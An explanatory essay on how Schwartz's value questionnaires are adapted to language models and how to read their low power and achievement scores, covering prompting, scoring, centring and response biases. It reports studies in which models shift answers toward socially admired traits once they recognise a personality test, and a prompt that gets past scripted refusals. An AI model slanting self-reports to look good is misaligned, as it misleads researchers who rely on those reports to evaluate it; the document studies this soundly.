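# Interpreting Schwartz value scores for AI models, with power and achievement as the main cases

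## Schwartz's theory and how values are measured in people

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of basic human values. It lists a small number of goals that people in all cultures recognise and that each person ranks by importance. Psychologists measure this ranking with questionnaires. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, found Schwartz's model in the literature more often than any other model of values.

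In the last few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They commonly report that the models rate benevolence (caring for the people one is close to) high and power low. Judging whether this is reassuring requires understanding the theory of human values first, because people also rate power lowest of the values on the original list, and "power" has a narrower meaning in the questionnaires than in everyday speech.

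### What Schwartz means by a value

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Holding across situations is the demanding condition, because badly wanting to win one tennis match isn't enough to show that someone values achievement. They would also have to want to come out ahead in other settings, such as at work and among the parents at their children's school.

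In Schwartz's theory, people also rank values by importance. Almost everyone approves of almost every value on the list, so we learn little from hearing that a person cares about honesty or safety. People differ in what they give up when two values conflict. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, list a "relatively enduring" order of importance as one of the features that all values share.

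Schwartz derived ten values from three things every human life has to deal with: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of groups. To check for gaps, researchers in 18 countries each added as many as six locally important values. The additions correlated with values already on the list and, according to Schwartz and Bardi, introduced no new motive.

Schwartz regarded the division into ten values as partly a matter of convenience, because values shade into one another like the colours on a colour wheel. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides them into 19 narrower values and tests these on 6,059 people from ten countries. One reason for the change was a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that measured separately two values that a single "security" score would combine. People who valued the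 stability of society tended to see immigration as harmful, but how much people valued their own safety did not predict their view of immigration.

| Group | Value (1992) | What it covers | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
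| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
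| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |

### The value circle

Earlier psychologists had also listed values, but Schwartz added a claim about how the values relate to one another. In his theory, they form a circle that runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition and conformity, benevolence and universalism, then back to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, and one action can serve both. Values become less compatible the farther apart they are on the circle, and those on opposite sides conflict.

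Two axes summarise the conflicts between values. One sets openness to change (new ideas, independence) against conservation (order, restraint, the status quo). The other sets self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) against self-transcendence (putting other people's interests first). Schwartz (2022) says that everyone experiences both conflicts, and gives power against universalism as an example of a nearly universal conflict between two individual values.

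Researchers test the circle by correlating every value with every other across many respondents. They then use a procedure called multidimensional scaling to plot the values on a two-dimensional map, placing values that rise and fall together close to each other. Schwartz and Cieciuch analyzed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found all 19 values in the predicted order. When the groups were analyzed separately, the fit was good on the map's first dimension in all 49 and on the second in 40. The fit was poor in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, have since recovered the 19 values in a sample of 9,590 people.

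Benevolence and power lie on opposite sides of the circle, so a respondent who rates one high should rate the other low. The finding that language models score high on benevolence and low on power is therefore closer to one observation than to two.

### Power and achievement

Schwartz originally defined power as "social status and prestige, control or dominance over people and resources" and achievement as "personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards". Both are self-enhancement values because they concern the respondent's own interests and standing. Someone who values power wants a position that lets them decide what others do or where the money goes, while someone who values achievement wants to perform well and have other people acknowledge it. For example, a surgeon who wants to run the department values power, and one who wants colleagues to name her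 as the best surgeon in the city values achievement, though many surgeons want both.

Because the definition of achievement refers to "social standards", somebody who practises the cello alone for the satisfaction of playing better does not count as valuing achievement. Schwartz and Bardi warn in a footnote that their achievement value is not the psychologist David McClelland's "need for achievement", which looks more like self-direction. In the 2012 paper, Schwartz and colleagues dropped competence from the definition and kept only the wish for others to judge one successful, although the table of definitions in the 2021 paper prints the older wording and marks it as unchanged. A low achievement score therefore does not show that someone doesn't care about doing a task well.

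The refinement split power into dominance, resources and face. Dominance is power over people, the ability to make them do what one wants. Resources is power through material assets. Face is maintaining one's public image, which serves power because prestige lets a person command others, and serves security because it wards off humiliation. Face is therefore on the border between power and security, and the 2021 analysis grouped it with the conservation values rather than with power.

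In the shortened questionnaire items that Schwartz and Cieciuch print, a dominance item describes someone who wants people to "do what she says", a resources item someone who wants to "be wealthy", and an achievement item someone who wants to "be successful". Another achievement item, about having people recognise what one achieves, leaned towards dominance in five of the 49 groups, so the two values overlap slightly. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that this is because recognition implies admiration, and admiration brings influence.

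In AI safety, power-seeking commonly means behaviour that gains control, access or resources, whatever the motive. None of these items is about power-seeking in that sense. A charity director who fights for a larger budget is seeking power in that sense, but may not care about status or command. People can therefore score low on the value of power and still do a lot of power-seeking for another purpose.

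### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), is a list of 56 or 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The power items are social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. The achievement items are successful, capable, ambitious and influential. Adolescents and people with little schooling found this abstract task hard.

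Schwartz devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for them. It consists of short descriptions of people, matched to the respondent's gender, and never mentions values. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them. A portrait for self-direction, reproduced in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." The questionnaire deliberately has respondents compare the person described with themselves, which keeps their attention on what that person wants, the only thing they know about him. If they compared themselves with the person, their attention might drift to parts of their self-image that have nothing to do with values.

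Three versions of the questionnaire are relevant here. The PVQ-40 measures the ten original values with 40 portraits of two sentences each. The PVQ-21 is the short form used in the European Social Survey, a large recurring poll. It has so few items that it can separate only seven of the ten values, so researchers have to merge some neighbouring values. The PVQ-RR, the revised version, measures the 19 values with three one-sentence portraits each, 57 in total. Its six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four of the six express some degree of likeness, because people tend to find values desirable and need finer distinctions at that end. Studies differ in how they number the answers. In the study of patients just mentioned, 1 meant "very much like me" and 6 meant "not like me at all", so a reader who compares raw scores between papers has to check which way the scale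 runs.

The content of "power" also differs between versions. In the SVS, it includes public image. The PVQ-40 has no item on public image, and its power score comes from two items on dominance and one on being rich. The PVQ-RR power score combines dominance and resources in equal parts. These scores are related, but a difference between two studies may come from the instrument.

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability, or how consistent its scores are, and its construct validity, or how well the scores measure what researchers take them to measure. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, rises towards 1 as answers to the items for one value correlate more strongly. Schwartz and Cieciuch report average alphas across the ten values of 0.76 for the PVQ-RR, 0.64 for the PVQ-40, 0.61 for the SVS and 0.57 for the PVQ-21.

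Achievement is the exception to the improvement, and even in people the PVQ-RR is at its weakest in the part of the circle where power and achievement lie. Achievement's average alpha was 0.60, and it passed Schwartz and Cieciuch's modest threshold of 0.60 in only 27 of the 49 groups. The statistical model that separates achievement, dominance and resources also fitted poorly. On the strictest of three criteria, its fit was acceptable in 22 groups, whereas the model for the self-transcendence values met that criterion in all 49. The fit was worse in less developed countries (the correlation between one fit index and the Human Development Index was 0.55), and Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that people draw fewer distinctions among kinds of self-interest where life is insecure.

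### How people score

Schwartz and Bardi collected SVS answers from 63 nations: representative or nearly representative samples from 13, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. They adjusted every sample's average rating to 4 to remove national differences in how people use the scale. In the representative samples, benevolence came first at 4.72, achievement sixth at 3.85 and power last at 2.35. Power also came last among teachers (2.38) and students (2.39), while achievement rose to fourth among students. In 83 per cent of samples, the order of values correlated at 0.80 or more with the common order. The main exceptions were the black African samples, where conformity came first.

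This ranking of values does not depend much on the choice of items or instrument, at least in people. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value into two halves, twenty times, and correlated the importance scores from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.82, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires, and 0.84 for the rank order of the values. In a study of 200 Israeli students, average ratings from a quite different instrument correlated 0.95 with those from the SVS.

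Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain this order by what groups need to function. Groups first need cooperation among their members, then productive work, and then some satisfaction of individual desires. Benevolence directly supports cooperation. The pursuit of power often means harming or exploiting others, so parents and teachers discourage it, though a society has to allow some striving for power to motivate effort and justify its hierarchies. Achievement ranks in the middle because it gets work done but can also lead people to show off at the group's expense. Schwartz and Bardi say openly that, on this account, the common ranking reflects what is socially desirable in most societies.

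Schwartz and Bardi's most useful advice is to compare a single profile with the norm for similar groups. Power ranked last of the ten values in their sample of American students, but its rating of 2.67 was about 0.7 standard deviations above the international student norm, so by comparison these students valued power rather highly. Teachers in Singapore also ranked power last, at 2.47, but that is close to the norm for teachers, so Schwartz and Bardi conclude that it "indicates no unusual rejection of power". A last-place rank alone is almost no evidence that a group rejects power, because nearly every human group ranks power last.

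The PVQ-RR shows the same pattern in different units. Schwartz and Cieciuch report centred scores, meaning each value score minus the respondent's average over all items. The median across the 49 groups was 0.79 for benevolence-caring, 0.08 for achievement, −1.33 for power-resources and −1.40 for power-dominance. A score of −1.4 is therefore ordinary for dominance but would be far from the human pattern for achievement, where the average was above −0.05 in three quarters of the groups. If a language model scores low on both power and achievement, the achievement score is the one that differs from typical human answers.

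Even that comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that the instrument measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. If the same items measure each value in both groups and are equally strongly related to it, researchers can compare the order of values and what each value correlates with. To compare average levels, they also need scalar invariance, which means that people with the same underlying value give the same ratings in both groups. Scalar invariance did not hold across the 49 groups for any part of the circle, and Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to publish norms for this reason. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* raises the same problem for the PVQ-21. A gap in average scores between people and AI models is unlikely to be easier to interpret than one between Poles and Peruvians.

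Values should also be stable over time. Adults keep much the same order of values over the years, which psychologists call ipsative (or profile) stability. Even after considerable upheaval such as migration, most of the order remains, though some priorities shift. Parenthood often leads women to value security more and openness to change less, but it typically does not have this effect on men.

The evidence on behaviour is more uneven. Schwartz and Bardi list studies from some twenty countries that tie value scores to voting, consumer purchases, choice of occupation, and cooperation or competition. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) examined how strongly each value relates to the everyday behaviours that express it. Stimulation and tradition had strong relations, power a moderate one, and achievement and benevolence only marginal ones. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social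 norms explain the weak relations. When people are expected to be helpful, those who care little about benevolence help anyway, so their behaviour no longer reveals their values. Since a high benevolence score is a weak guide to conduct in people, a weak link between score and behaviour in a language model would not be unique to machines. The link for power is somewhat stronger in people, so we can expect somewhat more of a model's power score.

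### What a human score takes for granted

Psychologists rarely state the assumptions behind these scores, because human respondents usually meet them. One assumption is that the same person rates all 57 portraits. Another is that this person will still exist next year and can be retested.

The respondent also has some knowledge of herself. The portraits are less demanding than the SVS because she need not have put her values into words, but she must recognise herself in a description and be willing to admit the likeness. There is some evidence on that willingness. Schwartz and Bardi cite work from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves in a good light was unrelated to the values they reported.

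The person answering the questionnaire also leads a life in which she could have status, money and success. When she says that a wealthy person whom others obey is "not like me", she is describing her attitude to things she could want, might be able to get, and would have to give something up for. It is much less clear what the same answer measures for a respondent with no bank account or career, such as an AI model, because the answer could be literally true without expressing any priority.

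A language model is such a respondent. Engineers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a text to continue, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. At a temperature setting of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable ones. A base model has been trained only to predict text and will continue any kind, including a questionnaire that an imaginary person is filling in. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests and answer in the character of a helpful assistant. The familiar chatbots run on instruction-tuned models.

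Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. In their simplest prompt, they stayed close to the instructions given to people and asked how much each person described "is like you". In other prompts, they defined "you" as someone with a particular name, someone of a given age and occupation, or someone devoted to obeying all rules and laws.

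## How a questionnaire becomes a score for a language model

A person filling in the PVQ reads a page of portraits and ticks a box beside each. To give the questionnaire to a language model, researchers have to turn that page into a prompt and the model's output into a number. The score can change depending on which instrument they choose, how they adapt its wording, what instruction they write, how many items they show at once, how they order the answer options, how they collect answers and handle refusals, and how they average and centre the results.

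### Choosing and wording the items

Personality questionnaires often mix forward-keyed items, where agreeing means more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing means less ("I keep my cool"). The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, because every portrait describes someone who holds the value being measured. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will therefore get high raw scores on all the values. Researchers who look only at the power items can't tell this habit from a real interest in power.

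The format of the items matters too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too many requests. For each tendency, he wrote 20 statements to rate and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (the average correlation was −0.07). These items don't measure Schwartz's values, but the result suggests that a "how much like you" rating and a choice in a scenario may not be interchangeable.

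PVQ portraits are worded to match the respondent's gender, but a language model has no gender. Rozen and colleagues used the male version in half of their runs and the female version in the other half. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote the portraits with "they" and "them". Using both gendered versions keeps the wording that psychologists have tested on people, while using "they" avoids suggesting a gender to the model.

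Other changes of wording can alter what an item measures. The appendix to Rozen and colleagues' paper gives an example of a dominance item, a portrait of a man who wants recognition for his abilities and admiration for his actions. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reproduces a very similar portrait from the PVQ-40, where it counts towards achievement. The appendix's version may be only a loose paraphrase, but if a study scored this portrait as dominance, its power score would partly measure achievement.

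Translation is a larger change. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete workplace questionnaires as those people. When the same model answered for the same person in Lithuanian and in English, its answers differed by an average of 0.26 scale points per item and correlated at 0.889. A difference that size could reverse the order of two values with similar scores, but it would not move power from the bottom of the ranking, since the human benchmark scores for achievement and dominance are almost 1.5 points apart.

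Models may also have been trained on the questionnaire. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, that a model trained on the test items may reproduce memorised patterns. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for this and found that models could reproduce at most 4.7 per cent of their items word for word. This is only mildly reassuring for the PVQ, because its English portraits, which hundreds of papers discuss, are probably more familiar to models than Lithuanian workplace items.

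### Instructing the model and showing it the items

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the instruction given to people, which asks them to think about "how much each person is or is not like you". Researchers usually keep this sentence and tell the model to give only a number. They must also decide whom "you" refers to. An instruction-tuned model will generally answer as its default assistant unless the prompt includes a persona, in which case the score describes the model's portrayal of that persona. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) pairs PVQ-RR items with randomly generated personas but also includes a condition with no persona, which makes it possible to see what effect the personas have.

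The researcher can then put all the items in one prompt or start a fresh conversation for each. Rozen and colleagues did the first with all 57 portraits, while Contreras did the second. In a single prompt, the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones, so consistent answers may come from the model continuing a pattern begun by chance. Separate conversations rule this out, but they are less like the way people take the test, since people remember their earlier answers.

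Rozen and colleagues tried both methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Under the plain instruction, the choice of method significantly affected how closely the larger model's ranking of values matched the human ranking (p = 0.004). For the smaller model, the choice made no significant difference when the prompt told it to prioritise a given value. Neither method was consistently closer to the human ranking. The number of items per prompt has had much larger effects in personality tests, for a reason discussed below under socially desirable answering.

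### Turning the output into numbers

Models can favour an answer because of its position in the list. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) gave OPT-13B, an early open model from Meta, a personality test and then repeated the same test with the answer options in reverse order. On a five-point scale, the model's openness score fell from 3.39 to 2.62 and its neuroticism score fell from 3.55 to 2.38.

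That model is now very old, but researchers still guard against the problem. Song and colleagues showed the PVQ scale in both directions and averaged the two results. Averaging cancels a preference for the first or last option, but it can also hide that the model has one. A model that always picks the first option scores 6 on every portrait in one order and 1 in the other, and its average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion. Papers should therefore report how much the scores differ between the two orders.

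The next choice is between having the model write an answer and reading the probabilities it assigns to the options. If $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, the expected score is

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k \, p_k$$

Temperature 0 exaggerates small differences when two answers are nearly tied. For example, a model that gives "2" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.45 answers 2 every time at temperature 0, while its expected score is 2.45. If a slight rewording reverses the two probabilities, the temperature-0 answer rises from 2 to 3, but the expected score rises only to 2.55.

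Averaging many sampled answers closely approximates the expected score. Contreras asked each item 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, the sampled averages correlated with the expected scores at 0.999. Researchers can therefore use repeated sampling when a company does not publish a model's probabilities. Many runs at temperature 0 are not a substitute, because a narrow error bar then shows only that the model gives the same answer repeatedly.

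Temperature can also change the scores substantially. When Rozen and colleagues asked Gemini Pro to answer as someone with a particular name, its centred score for power-resources was −3.09 at temperature 0 and −0.83 at 0.7. Benevolence-caring fell from 1.56 to −0.10, which moved it from third place to thirteenth. GPT-4's scores hardly changed under the same prompts (−2.60 and −2.58 for power-resources). A study run at only one temperature can't show whether a model's scores depend on temperature.

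Refusals were once a serious obstacle, because some models answered personality items with a scripted reminder that they were AI systems and could not make such assessments. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) added "Answer as if you were a person" to the prompt to get past these refusals. The instruction works, but it changes the question from one about the model to one about how a person would answer.

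Refusals are now rare in at least some tests. Contreras reports a refusal rate below 0.1 per cent for each of his 25 models, although his items concern observable chatbot behaviour and probably prompt fewer refusals than a portrait of someone who wants to be rich. Many prompts also do not allow a refusal. *Value Portrait* (2025) uses prompts that allow only one of six phrases as an answer, and some tell the model to answer even if it is not completely sure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) allowed open models to generate only valid answers.

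Requiring an answer gives a model that would have declined the question the same kind of score as a model with a clear preference. Leaving refusals out means that a model that declines the portrait about wealth but answers the two about dominance gets a power score based only on dominance, while other models' scores also reflect wealth. A careful paper would report refusals for each item and show whether the ranking is the same under both treatments.

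### Averaging and centring

Researchers average the answers to all the items for one value, which gives a raw score. Most then centre it, as Schwartz recommends for people. The centred score for value $v$ is

$$c_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_v$ is the respondent's average over the items for that value and $\bar{x}$ is the same respondent's average over all items in the questionnaire.

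Suppose model A averages 5.0 over all items and 4.0 on the power items, while model B averages 3.5 on both. A has the higher raw score for power. Centring subtracts each model's overall average from its power score, which gives A −1.0 and B 0.0. The order reverses because A rates power well below its other goals and B doesn't. Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so the centred comparison is usually the right one.

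Model B may still have no priorities, because a respondent who ignores the items and alternates between 3 and 4 would get the same result. In practice, five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire. A model that did this on the PVQ would get a centred score of zero on every value, which a careless reader could mistake for balanced priorities.

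Centring also has the drawback of making each value's score depend on the ratings of the others. If every value has the same number of items, a respondent's centred scores must add up to zero. Suppose a model rates all 19 values of the PVQ-RR at 4.0, and a new version still rates the two power values at 4.0 but rates the other 17 at 5.0. The overall average rises to 4.89, and the centred score on each power value falls from 0 to −0.89. The company that makes the model could announce that the new version values power less, although its answers to the power items haven't changed.

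Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) warn that ipsative scores from questionnaires where respondents choose between statements mix up how strongly a respondent endorses something with what the respondent trades it off against, and so do not support valid comparisons between respondents. The fixed total also creates negative correlations. With ten values that vary equally, the average correlation between centred scores must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if the model answers at random.

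Centred PVQ scores have the same constraint, but because the PVQ uses ratings rather than forced choices, the respondent's overall average is still available. If a paper reports this average alongside the centred scores, readers can recover the raw scores and see whether the ratings for power fell or the ratings for the other values rose.

### Agreement whatever the item

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the effect in human surveys. Reverse-keyed items reveal it, because a respondent who agrees with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted" can't be describing a consistent personality.

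In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) put 50 such items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a higher score always meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for forward-keyed ones. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and a program that always picks the strongest agreement scores 4. The average among 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of the people, but its result was not statistically significant.

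These models are long out of date. In 2026, Meyer and colleagues ran a larger test on 46 open models and ten proprietary ones, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2. They averaged each respondent's answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, without reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items. Someone with a strong trait should have a high forward-keyed average and a low reverse-keyed one, so the two averages should correlate negatively across respondents. Across five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models.

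Meyer and colleagues model each score as a combination of a trait, a response bias that pushes all of a respondent's answers in the same direction, and noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages, the bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences between respondents. That share is 81 to 90 per cent for the language models and 9 to 16 per cent for people. Some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so acquiescence is only part of the bias.

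Their figures describe differences between models, so they don't show that 81 per cent of any one model's score is bias. If 56 assistants have similar personalities, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between their scores. Most of the models sampled were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The proprietary models averaged about half the bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), but still more than twice that of the average human profile (0.09). The questionnaires covered personality and attitudes to risk, and nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for Schwartz's values.

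On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally call excellent. On balanced questionnaires, it fell to around zero. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers looked less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. This relation held when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, read probabilities instead of text, or showed earlier items in the same conversation. All PVQ items are forward-keyed, so a high alpha computed from a group of models' raw PVQ answers is weak evidence that the models have coherent values.

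Centring makes a power score much less affected by acquiescence. If a model adds the same amount $b$ to every answer, both $\bar{x}_v$ and $\bar{x}$ rise by $b$, and the difference between them stays the same. This depends on the bias being similar across all the items, and Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was most stable within a single questionnaire.

### Preference for respectable answers

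A respondent may also choose answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test. As the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on five traits shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, always towards the more admired end.

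Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random items more than 90 per cent of the time. Naming the test in the prompt shifted GPT-4's answers about as much as presenting five items at once. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing every item cut the shift roughly in half, to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence can't explain all of it.

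Most of GPT-4's one-item scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may reflect a tendency to avoid taking a position rather than honest answers. The experiment shows that the number of items changes the score, but not which score better describes the model. If values behave like personality traits here, putting all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into one prompt should still produce more socially desirable answers than presenting each in a separate conversation.

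The decomposition by Meyer and colleagues cannot measure how much of a profile comes from this habit. A model that agrees with every kind statement and disagrees with every unkind one answers just as a kind respondent would, so their method attributes the pattern to a trait. Centring cannot separate the two either, for the same reason. The table shows scores for an invented model on ten values, each measured with the same number of items. With no response bias, the model rates benevolence at 5, power at 3 and the other eight values at 4.

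| Response bias | Benevolence | Power | Other eight | Average | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adds 0.5 to every answer | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adds 2 to every answer, but the scale ends at 6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Halves every distance from 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
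| Adds 1 to benevolence, subtracts 1 from power | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |

Centring completely removes the small uniform lean. A strong lean makes benevolence almost indistinguishable from the average at the top of the scale, and centring can't restore the difference. Nor does it correct compression, where answers vary too little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found compression in their simulated employees, whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 within one questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for real people. Centring doesn't remove the preference for respectable answers either, and that preference doubles the apparent rejection of power.

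Okada and colleagues tested this preference on newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They had nine models answer as 50 invented personas with known personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction moved all five traits in the admired direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, each containing two almost equally flattering statements about different traits. The model had to indicate which statement was more accurate and by how much. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

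Scores from the pairs matched the personas' intended personalities less closely than ordinary ratings did, though the correlation was usually still 0.50 or more. To avoid the fixed-total problem, Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with a statistical model that estimates each trait separately. The experiment tested how far models can improve their image when told to, so it doesn't show how much they do so without being asked.

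This method is hard to apply to the power items. If Schwartz and Bardi are right that societies discourage the pursuit of power, a portrait of someone who wants to give orders will look worse than a portrait of someone who cares for her friends. A fair pair would have to match dominance with something about equally unflattering, such as wanting to show off. The model's choice would then show how it ranks the less admired goals against each other, but not how far it ranks power below kindness.

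## What models score on power and achievement, and what the scores can mean

In most published results, power ranks near the bottom of language models' values. Achievement usually does too, which is more surprising because people rank it in the middle. How low the scores are depends on the comparison. One study compares models with people, while the largest study compares each value only with the same model's other values.

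### The published scores

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran the whole questionnaire ten times on each model and compared the average scores with the median of the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed. All four models scored below that median on power, achievement and face, and above it on universalism. Three of the four also scored low on security. Their benevolence scores differed, and not all were above the median.

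In an unusual prompt, they told each model that its creators had designed it to have "a certain personality style" and asked how well each portrait matched the style its creators wanted. A low power score here is therefore the model's account of what Google, Anthropic or OpenAI intended. The researchers chose this wording because they don't think models have values of their own.

It's also hard to tell how large the differences from people were. The main chart shows $t$ values, which divide the gap between the model and the human median by the uncertainty of the model's average:

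$$t = \frac{\bar{c} - m}{s/\sqrt{10}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the model's average centred score, $m$ is the human median, and $s$ is the standard deviation across the ten runs. A gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a $t$ of 6.3, while a gap of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 gives only 3.2. A dark cell on the chart may therefore mean that a model's scores vary little between runs, even if the gap is small. The human median is taken over group averages, and many individuals fall well below their group's average. The study gives good evidence of the direction of the differences, but it doesn't show that the models would be unusual among individuals.

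*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* reports PVQ-40 answers from Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. It pools power and achievement into self-enhancement, so it can't separate the two. All three models favoured benevolence and universalism. Gemini and ChatGPT rated the self-enhancement items below the openness items, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference included zero. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower still. The interval for its extra drop runs from −5.28 to −0.10 in log odds, so the odds of a higher rating could be anywhere from 9 per cent to more than 99 per cent lower. DeepSeek probably rates these items lower than the other two models do, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

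### Scores from everyday advice

The largest set of scores comes from *Value Portrait*, which covers 44 models. It uses items meant to resemble what people actually ask chatbots, rather than a standard questionnaire. It started with about 1.1 million queries from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. Filtering left 26 queries from each source, 104 in total. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each, for 520 query-response pairs.

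To find out which values each response expresses, the researchers then recruited 681 people, about 46 for each pair, asked them how similar the response was to their own thoughts, and had them fill in the PVQ-21. A response became a power item if people who valued power tended to identify with it. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

To score a model, the researchers ask it the same question about each response, in six versions of the prompt, and centre the results.

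This method avoids relying on whether a response sounds like it expresses a value. The researchers had first asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed a chosen value, and only 9 of the 80 responses correlated with the intended value in people. For a query about what to do about loneliness, GPT-4o's attempt at a power response recommended "influential circles" and public recognition. A response that suggested getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues correlated with power at 0.37 and with achievement at 0.49.

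The drawback is that many power items have no obvious connection to power. One response defines love as a mix of emotional connection, shared experience and dedication. It correlates with power at 0.33 and with benevolence at −0.31, so favouring this definition moves a model towards a higher power score. Another response tells a husband who does most of the cooking that his wife should respect his comfort level or cook more herself. It correlates positively with both power (0.35) and benevolence (0.32), although these are on opposite sides of the value circle.

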